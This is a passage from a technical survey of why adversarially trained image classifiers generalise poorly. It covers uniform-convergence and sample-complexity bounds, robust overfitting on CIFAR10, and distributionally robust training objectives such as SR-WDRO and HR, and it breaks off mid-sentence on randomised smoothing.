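| Leader-follower | Optimisation error is zero | Generalisation gap |
| Simultaneous | The mixture's robust training loss is $V_{\text{sim}}$, the lowest for any mixture | The mixture's generalisation gap |
| Maxmin | Loss against one list of shifts is $V_{\text{maxmin}}$ | Robust training loss and generalisation gap |

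The maxmin classifier can have a large optimisation error even if both players compute their moves perfectly, as in the earlier example with two points and a threshold. Reaching an equilibrium does not by itself bound the generalisation gap, and any bound requires information about the hypothesis class, the data or the training algorithm.

### Bounds that hold for the whole class

A bound for one fixed classifier doesn't cover $\hat\theta$, which depends on the sample. Uniform convergence solves this problem by bounding the gap for every classifier in the class at once. Yin and colleagues state such a bound in terms of the Rademacher complexity of the robust losses,

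$$\mathcal R_N^{\text{rob}}=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\max_\theta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(C_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)\Big].$$

If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\beta$, every $\theta$ satisfies

$$R_{\mathcal D}(\theta)\;\le\;R_N(\theta)+2\mathcal R_N^{\text{rob}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

For a leader-follower equilibrium, $R_N(\theta)$ is $V_{\text{lead}}$. With 50,000 training points and $\beta=0.01$, the last term is only 0.022, so whether the bound is useful depends on the complexity. Suppose the networks are so flexible that, for any subset of the training points, some network fails under attack on exactly that subset. With the 0-1 loss, the complexity is then 1/2, so the bound is above 1.

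For linear classifiers, Yin and colleagues work out how the attack radius and the number of input dimensions, $m$, affect the complexity. If the classifier is the sign of $w\cdot x$ and the attacker can change each coordinate by $\varepsilon$, the worst-case margin is

$$y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

The attack subtracts the same amount from every margin. This amount can match random coin flips only to the extent that heads and tails are unequal, and their average is typically of size $1/\sqrt N$. But $\lVert w\rVert_1$ can be large. If the Euclidean length of $w$ is at most $W$, the sum of its absolute weights can reach $W\sqrt m$. The attack therefore adds at most

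$$\varepsilon W\sqrt{\frac mN}$$

to the complexity of the margins. Yin and colleagues also prove that the complexity under attack is never below the ordinary complexity, or below a fixed fraction of this extra term. If the limit $W$ applies to $\lVert w\rVert_1$ instead, the extra term is only $\varepsilon W/\sqrt N$, whatever the dimension. In their experiments on MNIST, penalising $\lVert w\rVert_1$ reduced the generalisation gap, and the gap grew with the dimension.

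The factor $\sqrt m$ is less of a concern for images, because their ordinary complexity also grows with the number of pixels. Ordinary complexity has no explicit dependence on dimension, but it grows with the Euclidean norm of the inputs, which is larger for images with more pixels. If the root mean square of the pixel values is $r$, the ordinary complexity is between 0.7 and 1 times $rW\sqrt{m/N}$. For $r=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the attack therefore raises the complexity by at most 9%, which is too little to explain a gap of 49 points.

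Yin and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for neural networks whose layers can stretch an input only by a limited factor in total. They contrast its $\sqrt m$ term with an earlier upper bound for ordinary learning that depends only logarithmically on dimension. The earlier bound also restricts a second norm of each weight matrix, so the two aren't quite comparable. In addition, a lower bound on complexity concerns the largest gap for any network in the class, and training may not select that network.

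### An example where robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues construct a problem in which every learning algorithm needs more data to withstand an attack. The labels $-1$ and 1 are equally likely, and an input with label $y$ is normally distributed with mean $y\theta^*$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt m$, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The standard deviation $\sigma$ can be as large as a small constant times $m^{1/4}$.

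A single labelled example $(x,y)$ is enough for 99% accuracy when there is no attacker. The learner sets $w=yx$ and classifies new inputs by the sign of $w\cdot x$. Each coordinate of $w$ may be mostly noise, but the noise largely averages out over $m$ coordinates. Under attack, this noise is harmful because it increases $\lVert w\rVert_1$, which determines how far the attacker can lower the margin.

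For example, suppose $m=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$, $\varepsilon=0.25$ and every coordinate of $\theta^*$ is 1. With one training example, the margin on new data has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the ordinary error rate is below 0.01%. The attacker can lower the margin by about 10,170, which raises the error rate to 53%. If the learner averages $yx$ over two examples, the error rate under attack is typically about 7%, and with three it is about 0.5%.

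Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt m$ is enough for robust learning when $\varepsilon$ is between $m^{-1/4}/4$ and $1/4$, and that no algorithm can succeed with fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt m/\log m$. At a fixed attack radius, robust learning therefore needs about $\sqrt m$ times as much data as ordinary learning, up to constants and a logarithm. The constants matter at realistic sizes, since $\varepsilon^2\sqrt m$ is only 3.5 for $\varepsilon=0.25$ and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR10 image. The theorem gives the rate at which the need for data grows with dimension, but not the number of images a robust network needs.

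For the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw $\theta^*$ at random. The attacker takes the best estimate $z$ of $\theta^*$ from the training data and moves every positive input by $-z$ and every negative input by $z$. Given what the learner knows, both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The attack is allowed if no coordinate of $z$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, which is likely when the sample is small.

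This attack depends on the training sample but not on the classifier. Even a learner who knows the attack in advance can't do better than chance, so moving second doesn't help. The lack of information about $\theta^*$ hurts the classifier in all three games.

Unlabelled data can supply the missing information. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled example is enough in this problem if the learner also has enough unlabelled ones. The unlabelled inputs form two clusters around $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, so the learner can use them to estimate $\theta^*$ up to its sign, then use the labelled example to determine the sign.

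The right hypothesis class can also remove the need for extra data. In a second problem from Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is $-1$ or 1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need about $\sqrt m$ times more data to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to $-1$ or 1, it undoes any shift smaller than 1, and a single example is enough. MNIST images are almost black and white, and a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR10. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than adversarial accuracy did.

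### When an exact equilibrium fails on new data

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) describes a class of VC dimension 1 for which a learner can solve the leader-follower game exactly and still fail on new data.

The construction uses $3N$ positively labelled points whose $\varepsilon$-balls don't overlap, and the class has one classifier for each choice of $N$ of them. Each classifier labels every location positive except one weak spot in the ball around each of its $N$ points. No two classifiers share a weak spot, so no pair of locations can receive all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is at most 1. But an attacker can make each classifier fail on its $N$ points.

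Suppose the true distribution is uniform over $2N$ of the points. The classifier whose weak spots lie around the other $N$ has zero robust loss. A training set of $N$ examples contains at most $N$ of these $2N$ points, so the learner can choose a classifier with no weak spots near them, and $V_{\text{lead}}=0$. But the learner can't tell which of the remaining points will occur in new data. On average, at least half of the chosen classifier's weak spots lie around points that do occur, so its expected robust error on new data is at least 25%.

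Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for all sample sizes into one class of VC dimension 1. If the learner must output a member of this class, no training set is large enough to guarantee low robust error on new data. The uniform-convergence bound has to use the complexity of the robust losses because they can follow almost any pattern even when the ordinary losses have low complexity.

The problem goes away if the learner can use predictors outside the class. In the construction with $3N$ points, a majority vote of any three different classifiers is always right, because at most one of them is wrong at any location. A secret random draw from $K$ different classifiers has a robust loss of at most $1/K$. If all $K$ have zero robust training loss, the draw is an equilibrium of the simultaneous sample game, and so is each of the $K$ classifiers played alone. These equilibria all have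 zero robust training loss, but they perform very differently on new data.

Montasser and colleagues prove in general that finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning if the learner may output a combination of classifiers. Their algorithm trains robust classifiers on small subsets of the data and combines them by boosting, which concentrates on points that earlier classifiers got wrong. It stops when their majority vote is correct at every location the attacker can reach from a training point. But finite VC dimension isn't necessary. If the attacker can move every input anywhere, only the two constant classifiers are worth considering, so the learner only has to find the more common label, however rich the class is.

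Montasser's 2026 proof for voting shows why using many classifiers helps. Let $f_S$ be a classifier with zero robust training error on a random sample $S$ of $N$ points. If the class has VC dimension $d$ and contains a classifier with zero robust error on the population, then, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\Pr_S\big(f_S(x')\ne y\big)\Big]\;\text{ is at most of order }\;\frac dN.$$

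An attacker who doesn't know the training set $S$ faces a randomised classifier. For any fixed attack rule, ordinary VC theory gives an expected loss of order $d/N$. The worst rule against the randomised classifier doesn't depend on the particular $S$, so the same bound applies to it. If the attacker knows $S$, the expected loss may stay above a fixed level no matter how large $N$ is.

A majority vote over the classifiers turns this result into a guarantee for a classifier that the attacker may know. If the majority is wrong at some $x'$, at least half of the classifiers are wrong there, so by Markov's inequality the robust error of the vote is at most twice the loss of the random draw.

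### A limited number of corruptions

Another way to control the gap is to limit the attacker's options. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, model a zero-sum game in which the attacker has at most $k$ possible corruptions for each input. A mixed attack on a sample of $N$ points then consists of $N$ probability distributions, each over at most $k$ options.

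To come within $\alpha$ of the best robust error in the class with probability at least $1-\beta$, the learner needs

$$N=O\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\big(d\,k\log k+\log\tfrac1\beta\big)\Big)$$

examples. An earlier bound by Feige, Mansour and Schapire was of order $\log(\lvert\mathcal H\rvert/\beta)/\alpha^4$, where $\lvert\mathcal H\rvert$ is the number of classifiers, so it applied only to finite classes.

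Montasser and colleagues explain that the proof by Attias and colleagues bounds the complexity of all weighted averages of classifiers, so it also covers a single classifier that minimises robust training error. Attias and colleagues combine classifiers only to make the computation easier.

Raising $k$ from 10 to 100 multiplies $k\log k$ by 20. For images, $k$ is far larger. With $\varepsilon=8/255$, each of the 3,072 8-bit numbers in a CIFAR10 image can take up to 17 values, so there are about $17^{3072}$ possible corruptions. The logarithm of this number is only about 8,700, so a bound that depends on $\log k$ is much smaller, though still large.

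Montasser and colleagues achieved roughly this dependence in 2019 by combining classifiers. They also showed that a learner restricted to the class sometimes needs at least a factor of $\log k$. According to Montasser's 2026 paper, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour later obtained the logarithmic dependence for a single classifier from the class, and voting removes $k$ from the bound. The table omits constants, smaller logarithmic factors and confidence terms.

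| Result | Examples needed | Best robust error must be zero | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attias and colleagues, 2018 | $d\,k\log k/\alpha^2$ | no | One classifier from the class is enough |
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | $d\log k/\alpha$ | yes | Vote |
| Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2022 | $d\log k/\alpha$ | yes | One classifier from the class is enough |
| Montasser, 2026 | $d/\alpha$ | yes | Vote |

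### What to measure on new data

The robust loss $R_{\mathcal D}(\theta)$ is the natural measure for a classifier that commits first. A low loss against the training attack can be misleading even on new images, as it was for the network that Robey and colleagues trained against single gradient-sign steps.

In a simultaneous game, one may also want to know whether the attacker's strategy works on new data. The duality gap measures both players. For a distribution $p$ over classifiers and a distribution $q$ over attack rules, it is

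$$\max_A\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p}\,\varphi_{\mathcal D}(\theta,A)\;-\;\min_\theta\mathbb E_{A\sim q}\,\varphi_{\mathcal D}(\theta,A),$$

where $\varphi_{\mathcal D}$ is the payoff of the population game. The duality gap is zero exactly when $p$ and $q$ form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise it is the sum of two shortfalls, the amount by which the classifier's worst-case loss exceeds $V_{\text{sim}}$ and the amount by which the loss that the attacker can guarantee falls short of it. Measuring the attacker's shortfall requires an attack rule, not just a list of $N$ shifts.

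The duality gap and the robust loss can rank classifiers differently. In the earlier example of two bell curves centred at $-2$ and $2$, the equilibrium has the boundary at 0, the attacker moving each class 0.5 towards the other, and an error rate of 6.7%.

| Boundary | Attack rule | Classifier's worst-case error | Error the attacker can guarantee | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Move by 0.5 | 7.6% | 6.7% | 0.9 points |
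| 0 | Move by 0.3 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 2.2 points |

The second row has the larger duality gap but the better classifier. A developer who only deploys the classifier should compare robust losses. The duality gap is more useful for checking whether a pair of strategies is close to equilibrium.

### How the training algorithm affects the gap

Unlike uniform convergence, stability analysis takes into account how an algorithm reaches its classifier. It compares two runs of the same algorithm on training sets that differ in one example. If the two classifiers stay close, no single example has much influence, and the generalisation gap is small on average.

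Hosseini and colleagues analyse gradient training with a convex loss, spread over several computers. Two runs with almost equal weights can have very different worst-case shifts, because the worst point may switch from one side of the ball to the other. At learning rate $\mu$, this can separate the runs by up to $2\mu L_x\varepsilon$ in each step, where $L_x$ limits how quickly the gradient with respect to the weights changes with the input. The replaced example adds another $2\mu L/N$ on average, where $L$ limits the slope of the loss in the weights. For a single computer, the bound after $T$ steps is

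$$\big|\mathbb E\big[R_{\mathcal D}(\hat\theta)-R_N(\hat\theta)\big]\big|\;\le\;2L\mu T\Big(L_x\varepsilon+\frac LN\Big).$$

With $L=L_x=1$, $\mu=0.01$, $T=1{,}000$, $N=50{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the bound is 0.63. It would be 0.0004 at $\varepsilon=0$, so almost all of it comes from the attack. The optimisation error falls in proportion to $1/(\mu T)$, apart from a term of order $\mu$. Hosseini and colleagues therefore recommend stopping before the growing generalisation gap outweighs the gain from further optimisation.

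The attack term in the bound doesn't shrink with more data, but this is partly a weakness of the proof. For logistic regression with bounded weights and inputs, Yin and colleagues' complexity bound tends to zero as $N$ grows. Hosseini and colleagues' experiments can't show whether more data helps, because they use only 100 training examples with 200 features, shared among ten computers. In these experiments, the gap grew with both the attack radius and the number of steps, as the bound predicts. Well-connected computers had smaller gaps than isolated ones.

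The order of updates during training is separate from the order of play, and it can decide whether training converges even when the order of play has no effect on the value. With nested updates, the algorithm searches for the worst shifts before each change to the weights. With simultaneous updates, both players take one gradient step from their current positions. Suppose the payoff is $\theta a$, where the weight $\theta$ and the shift $a$ both lie between $-1$ and 1. All three games have value zero, and $\theta=a=0$ is an equilibrium in pure strategies. Simultaneous steps of size $\eta$ change $(\theta,a)$ to $(\theta-\eta a,\;a+\eta\theta)$, which multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so the players spiral outwards until they reach the limits. With nested updates, the attacker plays 1 or $-1$, according to the sign of $\theta$, and each weight step moves $\theta$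 towards zero until it is within $\eta$ of zero.

Simultaneous updates can be more stable than an exact nested search. If the algorithm stores a shift for each example and changes it in small gradient steps, two runs that start with the same shifts separate gradually. An exact nested search can move a shift from one side of the ball to the other in a single step. Simultaneous updates may therefore reduce the generalisation gap, but they can also miss strong attacks, which increases the optimisation error. A fair comparison has to measure both methods' robust loss on new data under the same strong attack.

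### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this problem in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). Their main finding, as summarised by Liu, Wang and colleagues in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), is that robustness on test data begins to decline shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate and keeps declining with further training. Explicit regularisation and data augmentation did no better than stopping early. In Robey and colleagues' later experiment, test accuracy also fell between the best and last checkpoints of standard training.

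During this phase, the robust training loss keeps falling, so the network moves closer to the leader-follower equilibrium of the sample game, but its loss on new data rises. Early stopping helps because it ends training before the network reaches that equilibrium.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares four attack radii on CIFAR10, from 2/255 to 8/255, and finds that robust overfitting is relatively mild at 2/255 and worse at larger radii. The paper looks for the cause in the features that networks learn for each class.

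Other recent work points to memorisation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that adversarially trained networks become highly confident about both the original and the altered version of the same training image, and proposes a training method that discourages this. In its review of earlier studies, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names memorisation of non-robust examples as one of two main factors. The other is sharp loss landscapes, in which small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. It reports that early stopping and weight averaging only partly solve the problem. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further explanations based on stability, training dynamics and the complexity of the functions that a robust network must represent.

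Liu and colleagues emphasise statistical error, the difference between the training sample and the true distribution. They also tested training against shifts of the whole data distribution, where the adversary is limited in how far it moves data points on average rather than how far it moves each one. This method also overfitted, so they added an allowance for sampling error to the objective.

Statistical error explains why a gap can exist, but not why it widens at a particular point in training. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound limits what any algorithm can achieve with a given sample and doesn't involve training time. Hosseini and colleagues' stability bound grows with training time, but when the learning rate varies, it grows with the sum of the rates. It should therefore rise more slowly after the learning rate falls, yet robust overfitting usually begins then, plausibly because smaller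 steps let the network fit details of individual training images more precisely than larger steps would. The stability bound doesn't capture this effect, and its proof covers only convex losses.

More data from the true distribution reduces the statistical error, and the result on unlabelled examples shows that even inputs without labels can help. New examples drawn from a generative model fitted to the $N$ training examples add no information about the true distribution. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm that starts from $N$ examples, including one that generates more. Generated images could still improve a network that makes poor use of its training set, and a generator trained on other images could add information that the $N$ examples lack.

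## Training objectives that allow for sampling error

Robust loss tends to be lower on the training set than on new data. One remedy is to give the attacker more power during training than it will have at test time. If the extra power covers the difference between the training set and the true distribution, the value of the training game is an upper bound on the robust loss on new data.

In this enlarged game the attacker chooses a whole distribution $Q$ of labelled inputs from a set $\mathcal U$ built around the training data, and the classifier solves

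$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,L\big(C_\theta(x),y\big).$$

This is distributionally robust optimisation. Let $Q_\theta$ be the distribution of new data after the worst shifts against $\theta$. If $\mathcal U$ contains $Q_\theta$, the inner maximum is at least $R_{\mathcal D}(\theta)$, however rich the hypothesis class is. It is difficult to make $\mathcal U$ large enough to contain $Q_\theta$ with high probability but small enough for the bound to be useful.

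### Sets based on moving probability

The Wasserstein distance $W_1(P,Q)$ measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn the distribution $P$ into $Q$. A plan for doing so specifies how much probability to move from each place to each other place, and $W_1(P,Q)$ is the smallest average distance moved under any plan.

An attacker with a Wasserstein budget of $\varepsilon$ can move some points further than $\varepsilon$ if it moves others less. In the first section's example, the classifier's threshold is 0.5, the negative points are 0.1 and 0.45, and the positive points are 0.7 and 0.9. With an average budget of 0.1, the attacker can move the four points a total distance of 0.4. Moving 0.45 just past the threshold uses a little over 0.05, and moving 0.7 down to 0.5 uses 0.2. These two moves lower accuracy to 50%, compared with 75% when no point can move further than 0.1. If the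 attacker can split a point's probability, it can use the remaining distance to move part of the point at 0.9, which lowers accuracy to about 41%.

Standard adversarial training is the special case that limits how far each data point can move, instead of the average distance. Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, call this the type-∞ Wasserstein version. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed budget with a penalty on moving the data. For smooth losses, they prove that their procedure achieves moderate robustness and give a certificate for the population loss.

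A Wasserstein set can in principle cover sampling error too, but Bennouna and Van Parys warn that it may have to be very large. It contains the true distribution only if training images can be matched to new ones with an average distance within the set's radius, and photographs of different objects usually differ by far more than 8/255 per pixel. Moving inputs also can't correct the share of each class. If 8% of training images show cats but 10% of all images do, the attacker would have to change labels, which these methods usually don't allow.

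In experiments, too, the Wasserstein set alone doesn't prevent robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with UDR, a Wasserstein form of adversarial training. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 53.2% and ended at 46.6%. With standard adversarial training, accuracy fell from 52.9% to 45.2%, so robust overfitting was almost as severe with the Wasserstein set.

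### A second budget for sampling error

Random sampling gives some kinds of input too much weight and others too little. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this type of error:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_zP(z)\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}.$$

Suppose the developer fixes a classifier before drawing the sample, and its error rate on the population is $q$. The probability that its error rate on $N$ random points is $e$ or less, where $e<q$, is at most $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\mathrm{KL}$ is the divergence between the error rates $e$ and $q$. An attacker who may reweight the sample up to a divergence of $\gamma$ therefore accounts for sampling error in all but a fraction of at most $e^{-\gamma N}$ of samples.

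However, KL divergence can't replace the shifts. If $P$ puts probability where $Q$ has none, the divergence is infinite, even if $Q$ has the same probability very close by. Van Parys (2021), in *Efficient Data-Driven Optimization with Noisy Data*, notes that sets defined by KL divergence have good statistical properties on noiseless data but may lead to fragile decisions when the distribution shifts.

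Liu and colleagues combine the two measures. Their attacker first moves the training distribution $\hat{\mathcal D}_N$ within a budget $\varepsilon$, then reweights the result within a budget $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal U_{\varepsilon,\gamma}=\big\{Q:\ W_1(\hat{\mathcal D}_N,P)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{KL}(P,Q)\le\gamma\ \text{ for some } P\big\}.$$

They call the method statistically robust WDRO (SR-WDRO) and also allow other Wasserstein distances, but their experiments use this one.

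The default in the experiments is $\gamma=0.1$, which is a lot of power. If the moves alone cause errors on 10% of the training points, reweighting can raise the error rate to 28%. From 40%, it can raise it to 62%. Even if the moves cause no errors, $Q$ may put some probability on places where $P$ has none, up to a total of

$$1-e^{-\gamma}\approx9.5\%.$$

The attacker can put this probability mass on any input paired with a wrong label, as long as the data space allows that pair. The exact training value for the 0-1 loss is then at least 9.5% for every classifier.

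### The certificate and the sample it needs

Let $\bar R_{\varepsilon,\gamma}(\theta)$ be the highest expected loss that the attacker can reach in $\mathcal U_{\varepsilon,\gamma}$. Liu and colleagues prove that for any slack $\sigma>0$,

$$\Pr\Big[R_{\mathcal D}(\theta)\le\bar R_{\varepsilon+\sigma,\gamma}(\theta)\ \text{ for all }\theta\Big]\;\ge\;1-\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{\kappa(\delta)}e^{-\gamma N},\qquad\delta=\frac{\sigma}{\mathrm{diam}+1}.$$

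Here diam is the largest distance between two points in the data space, and the covering number $\kappa(\delta)$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover that space. The left side of the inequality inside the brackets is the ordinary robust loss, which limits every shift to $\varepsilon$. The attacker on the right side is stronger because its budget limits only the average shift, and because it also has the slack $\sigma$ and the reweighting.

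The slack is necessary because a finite training set has infinite KL divergence from a continuous distribution. With the slack, the attacker can spread each training point over its surroundings. The proof treats a distribution roughly as a histogram with one bar per ball. At most $(4/\delta)^{\kappa(\delta)}$ histograms need to be considered separately, and each has a probability of at most $e^{-\gamma N}$ of being a misleading sample. Adding up these probabilities gives the bound.

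Because the bound holds for all $\theta$ at once, it covers the trained network, and the number of weights doesn't appear in it. The price is the covering number. For the certificate to hold with probability at least $1-\beta$, the sample size must satisfy

$$N\ge\frac{\kappa(\delta)\ln(4/\delta)+\ln(1/\beta)}{\gamma}.$$

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that $\kappa$ grows exponentially with dimension, but argue that it isn't excessive in practice because images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. They cite intrinsic dimensions of about 13 for MNIST and 26 for CIFAR10.

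To test this argument, suppose the data fill a unit cube whose dimension is the data's intrinsic dimension, and measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate. Let $\sigma=8/255$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$. The cube's diameter is 1, so $\delta=4/255$, and covering the cube takes 32 balls along each dimension.

| Intrinsic dimension | Balls needed | Training points needed |
|---|---|---|
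| 1 | 32 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 57,000 |
| 13 (MNIST) | $3.7\times10^{19}$ | $2.0\times10^{21}$ |
| 26 (CIFAR10) | $1.4\times10^{39}$ | $7.5\times10^{40}$ |

CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, too few for the certificate to guarantee anything. A coarser cover doesn't help. With two balls along each of 26 dimensions, the bound still requires 1.9 billion images, and the slack rises to 0.5, which is enough to turn every picture grey. Keeping the sample at 50,000 would require a $\gamma$ above 3,700, which lets the attacker put almost all the probability wherever it chooses.

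Labels make the requirement stricter in two ways. Ten classes need ten times as many balls. Liu and colleagues also prevent label changes by assigning them a very large distance, which enters the diameter and makes $\delta$ smaller.

### When the enlarged game has equilibria

Liu and colleagues prove that a leader-follower equilibrium exists if the classifier's parameters form a compact set and the loss is non-negative, lower semicontinuous in the parameters and upper semicontinuous in the labelled input. The attacker then has a best reply because $\mathcal U_{\varepsilon,\gamma}$ is compact under weak convergence. They also limit how fast the loss may grow with distance, but this condition holds automatically because they assume a compact data space.

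The result for a Nash equilibrium also assumes that the parameter set is convex and that the loss is convex in $\theta$. The min-max and max-min values are then equal, and if the parameter set is also compact, the classifier has an optimal choice.

The attacker needs no such extra condition, because a mixture of two distributions in $\mathcal U_{\varepsilon,\gamma}$ is also in the set and the expected loss is linear in $Q$. The classifier has to pick a single $\theta$, and averaging the weights of two networks can produce a network worse than either. Without convexity, the min-max value can therefore exceed the max-min value, as in the triangle example when the attacker may randomise.

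### What the extra budget does in training

For each batch, the algorithm first uses the Wasserstein method to search for bad shifts. It then solves a small convex problem for the weights $w_i$ that maximise the weighted loss, subject to a KL divergence of at most $\gamma$ between equal weights and the new ones. Finally, it takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. In a batch of two images with losses of 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.1$ changes the weights from 0.5 each to 0.29 and 0.71. Training took about 13% longer per epoch than standard adversarial training.

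The table gives average test accuracy over three runs with ResNet-18. Both training and testing used an attack radius of 8/255, and the test attack was ten-step PGD. HR is an earlier method by Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys that also uses KL divergence.

| Data and method | Unaltered images | Attacked, best checkpoint | Attacked, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, standard | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% |
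| CIFAR10, UDR | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% |
| CIFAR10, HR | 83.95% | 51.23% | 47.32% |
| CIFAR10, SR-WDRO | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% |
| CIFAR100, standard | 57.42% | 29.37% | 21.87% |
| CIFAR100, UDR | 56.20% | 29.35% | 22.07% |
| CIFAR100, HR | 56.69% | 28.35% | 21.15% |
| CIFAR100, SR-WDRO | 56.71% | 28.95% | 23.09% |

The KL budget more than halves the decline on CIFAR10, from 7.8 points with standard training to 3.4. The decline on CIFAR100 shrinks less, from 7.5 points to 5.9. With a larger network, WideResNet28-10, the decline on CIFAR10 falls from 6.8 points with standard training to 2.6 with SR-WDRO.

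But standard training with early stopping still does better on both data sets. Its best checkpoint reaches 52.9% on CIFAR10, whereas SR-WDRO never exceeds 52.0%. So the method makes long training less harmful without raising the peak. A larger budget also lowers ordinary accuracy, from 84.8% at $\gamma=0$ to 80.4% at $\gamma=0.2$.

Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, accuracy was 41.6% for standard training and 44.1% for SR-WDRO. Training with a larger radius than the one used in testing achieves some of this gain without a KL budget. When Liu and colleagues trained at 12/255 and tested at 8/255, standard training reached 44.5% and SR-WDRO 46.9%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 79.6% and 76.3%, respectively.

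These results don't test the certificate. Apart from the sample size, the main experiments use the same radius for training and testing, which leaves no slack. The weights apply only to images in the batch, so the attacker can't assign probability to new points, and projected ascent may miss the worst shifts. The computed training loss can therefore be lower than the certified loss. In practice, the KL term serves to give hard examples more weight.

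### The earlier version with the Lévy-Prokhorov metric

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, use a set that Bennouna and Van Parys had proposed the year before. It replaces Wasserstein distance with a variant of the Lévy-Prokhorov metric, which ignores how far points move beyond the limit and counts only how many do:

$$\mathrm{LP}_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\min_{\text{plans}}\Pr\big[\text{a point moves further than }\varepsilon\big].$$

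The attacker may move every data point by up to $\varepsilon$ and may move a share $\alpha$ of the data anywhere, including to another label. It can then reweight the resulting data up to a KL divergence of $r$. The share $\alpha$ is meant to account for poisoning, in which someone corrupts part of the training set. With $\alpha=r=0$, the method is standard adversarial training.

This set follows the usual threat model more closely than a Wasserstein set does. In the usual model, the attacker can shift each new input only up to a limit, whereas a Wasserstein attacker can exceed that limit at many points by shifting others less. Bennouna and colleagues also prove that their loss is asymptotically the smallest possible. Any training loss that is lower for some classifier and some data set will, for some distribution and attacker, fail with a probability that decays more slowly than $e^{-rN}$.

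Their finite-sample certificate has the same form as Liu and colleagues', with a failure probability of at most $(4/\delta)^{\kappa(\delta)}e^{-rN}$. It requires the training radius to exceed the test radius by at least $\delta$, and $\alpha$ to exceed the poisoned share by at least $\delta$. So $\alpha$ must be positive even if no data is poisoned. Since the covering number is the same kind of quantity, the required sample is again far too large to be feasible for images.

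For their test of robust overfitting, Bennouna and colleagues set $\alpha=0$, which the certificate doesn't allow. The error rate on attacked CIFAR10 test images at the end of training was 53.9% for standard adversarial training, 52.0% for TRADES and 49.6% for HR. Standard training with early stopping gave 46.9%. They acknowledge that this beats HR's last checkpoint, but argue that early stopping may be unstable on real data because performance changes steeply around the best checkpoint. HR's test loss fell throughout training, so the developer doesn't have to choose when to stop.

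Another experiment used a random quarter of CIFAR10 for training, with 10% of the labels flipped, and attacked the test images with changes of up to 0.1 in Euclidean distance. HR had an error rate of 36.6%, compared with 40.6% for standard adversarial training. Without the flipped labels, the rates were 33.0% and 33.8%, so most of the advantage comes from handling corrupted labels. HR was also tuned over 64 combinations of settings on the validation data, compared with four for standard training. With flipped labels, HR's training loss stayed above its loss on attacked test images with high probability, unlike the losses of the other methods shown. This is encouraging evidence about the method, but it doesn't make the theorem apply.

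Bennouna and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of robust overfitting. They assume that on every data set the min-max classifier and its worst attack form a pure Nash equilibrium. The generalisation gap of adversarial training then equals the gap of ordinary training on attacked data plus a non-negative term. This term is a network's loss under attacks designed against it minus its loss under attacks designed against a network trained on another sample.

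They conclude that adversarial training generalises worse than ordinary training. The theorem doesn't quite support this, because its baseline is training on attacked data, not clean data. With an unlimited attack radius, for example, only constant classifiers are worth considering, so the robust generalisation gap can be smaller than the ordinary one. The equilibrium assumption may also fail for neural networks. Like other accounts based on statistical error, the theorem doesn't explain when the gap starts to widen.

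### Certificates for single inputs

A different kind of guarantee avoids the training sample altogether. Randomised smoothing takes a trained classifier, adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and a label wins with probability $p>1/2$, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within a straight-line distance of

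$$s\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

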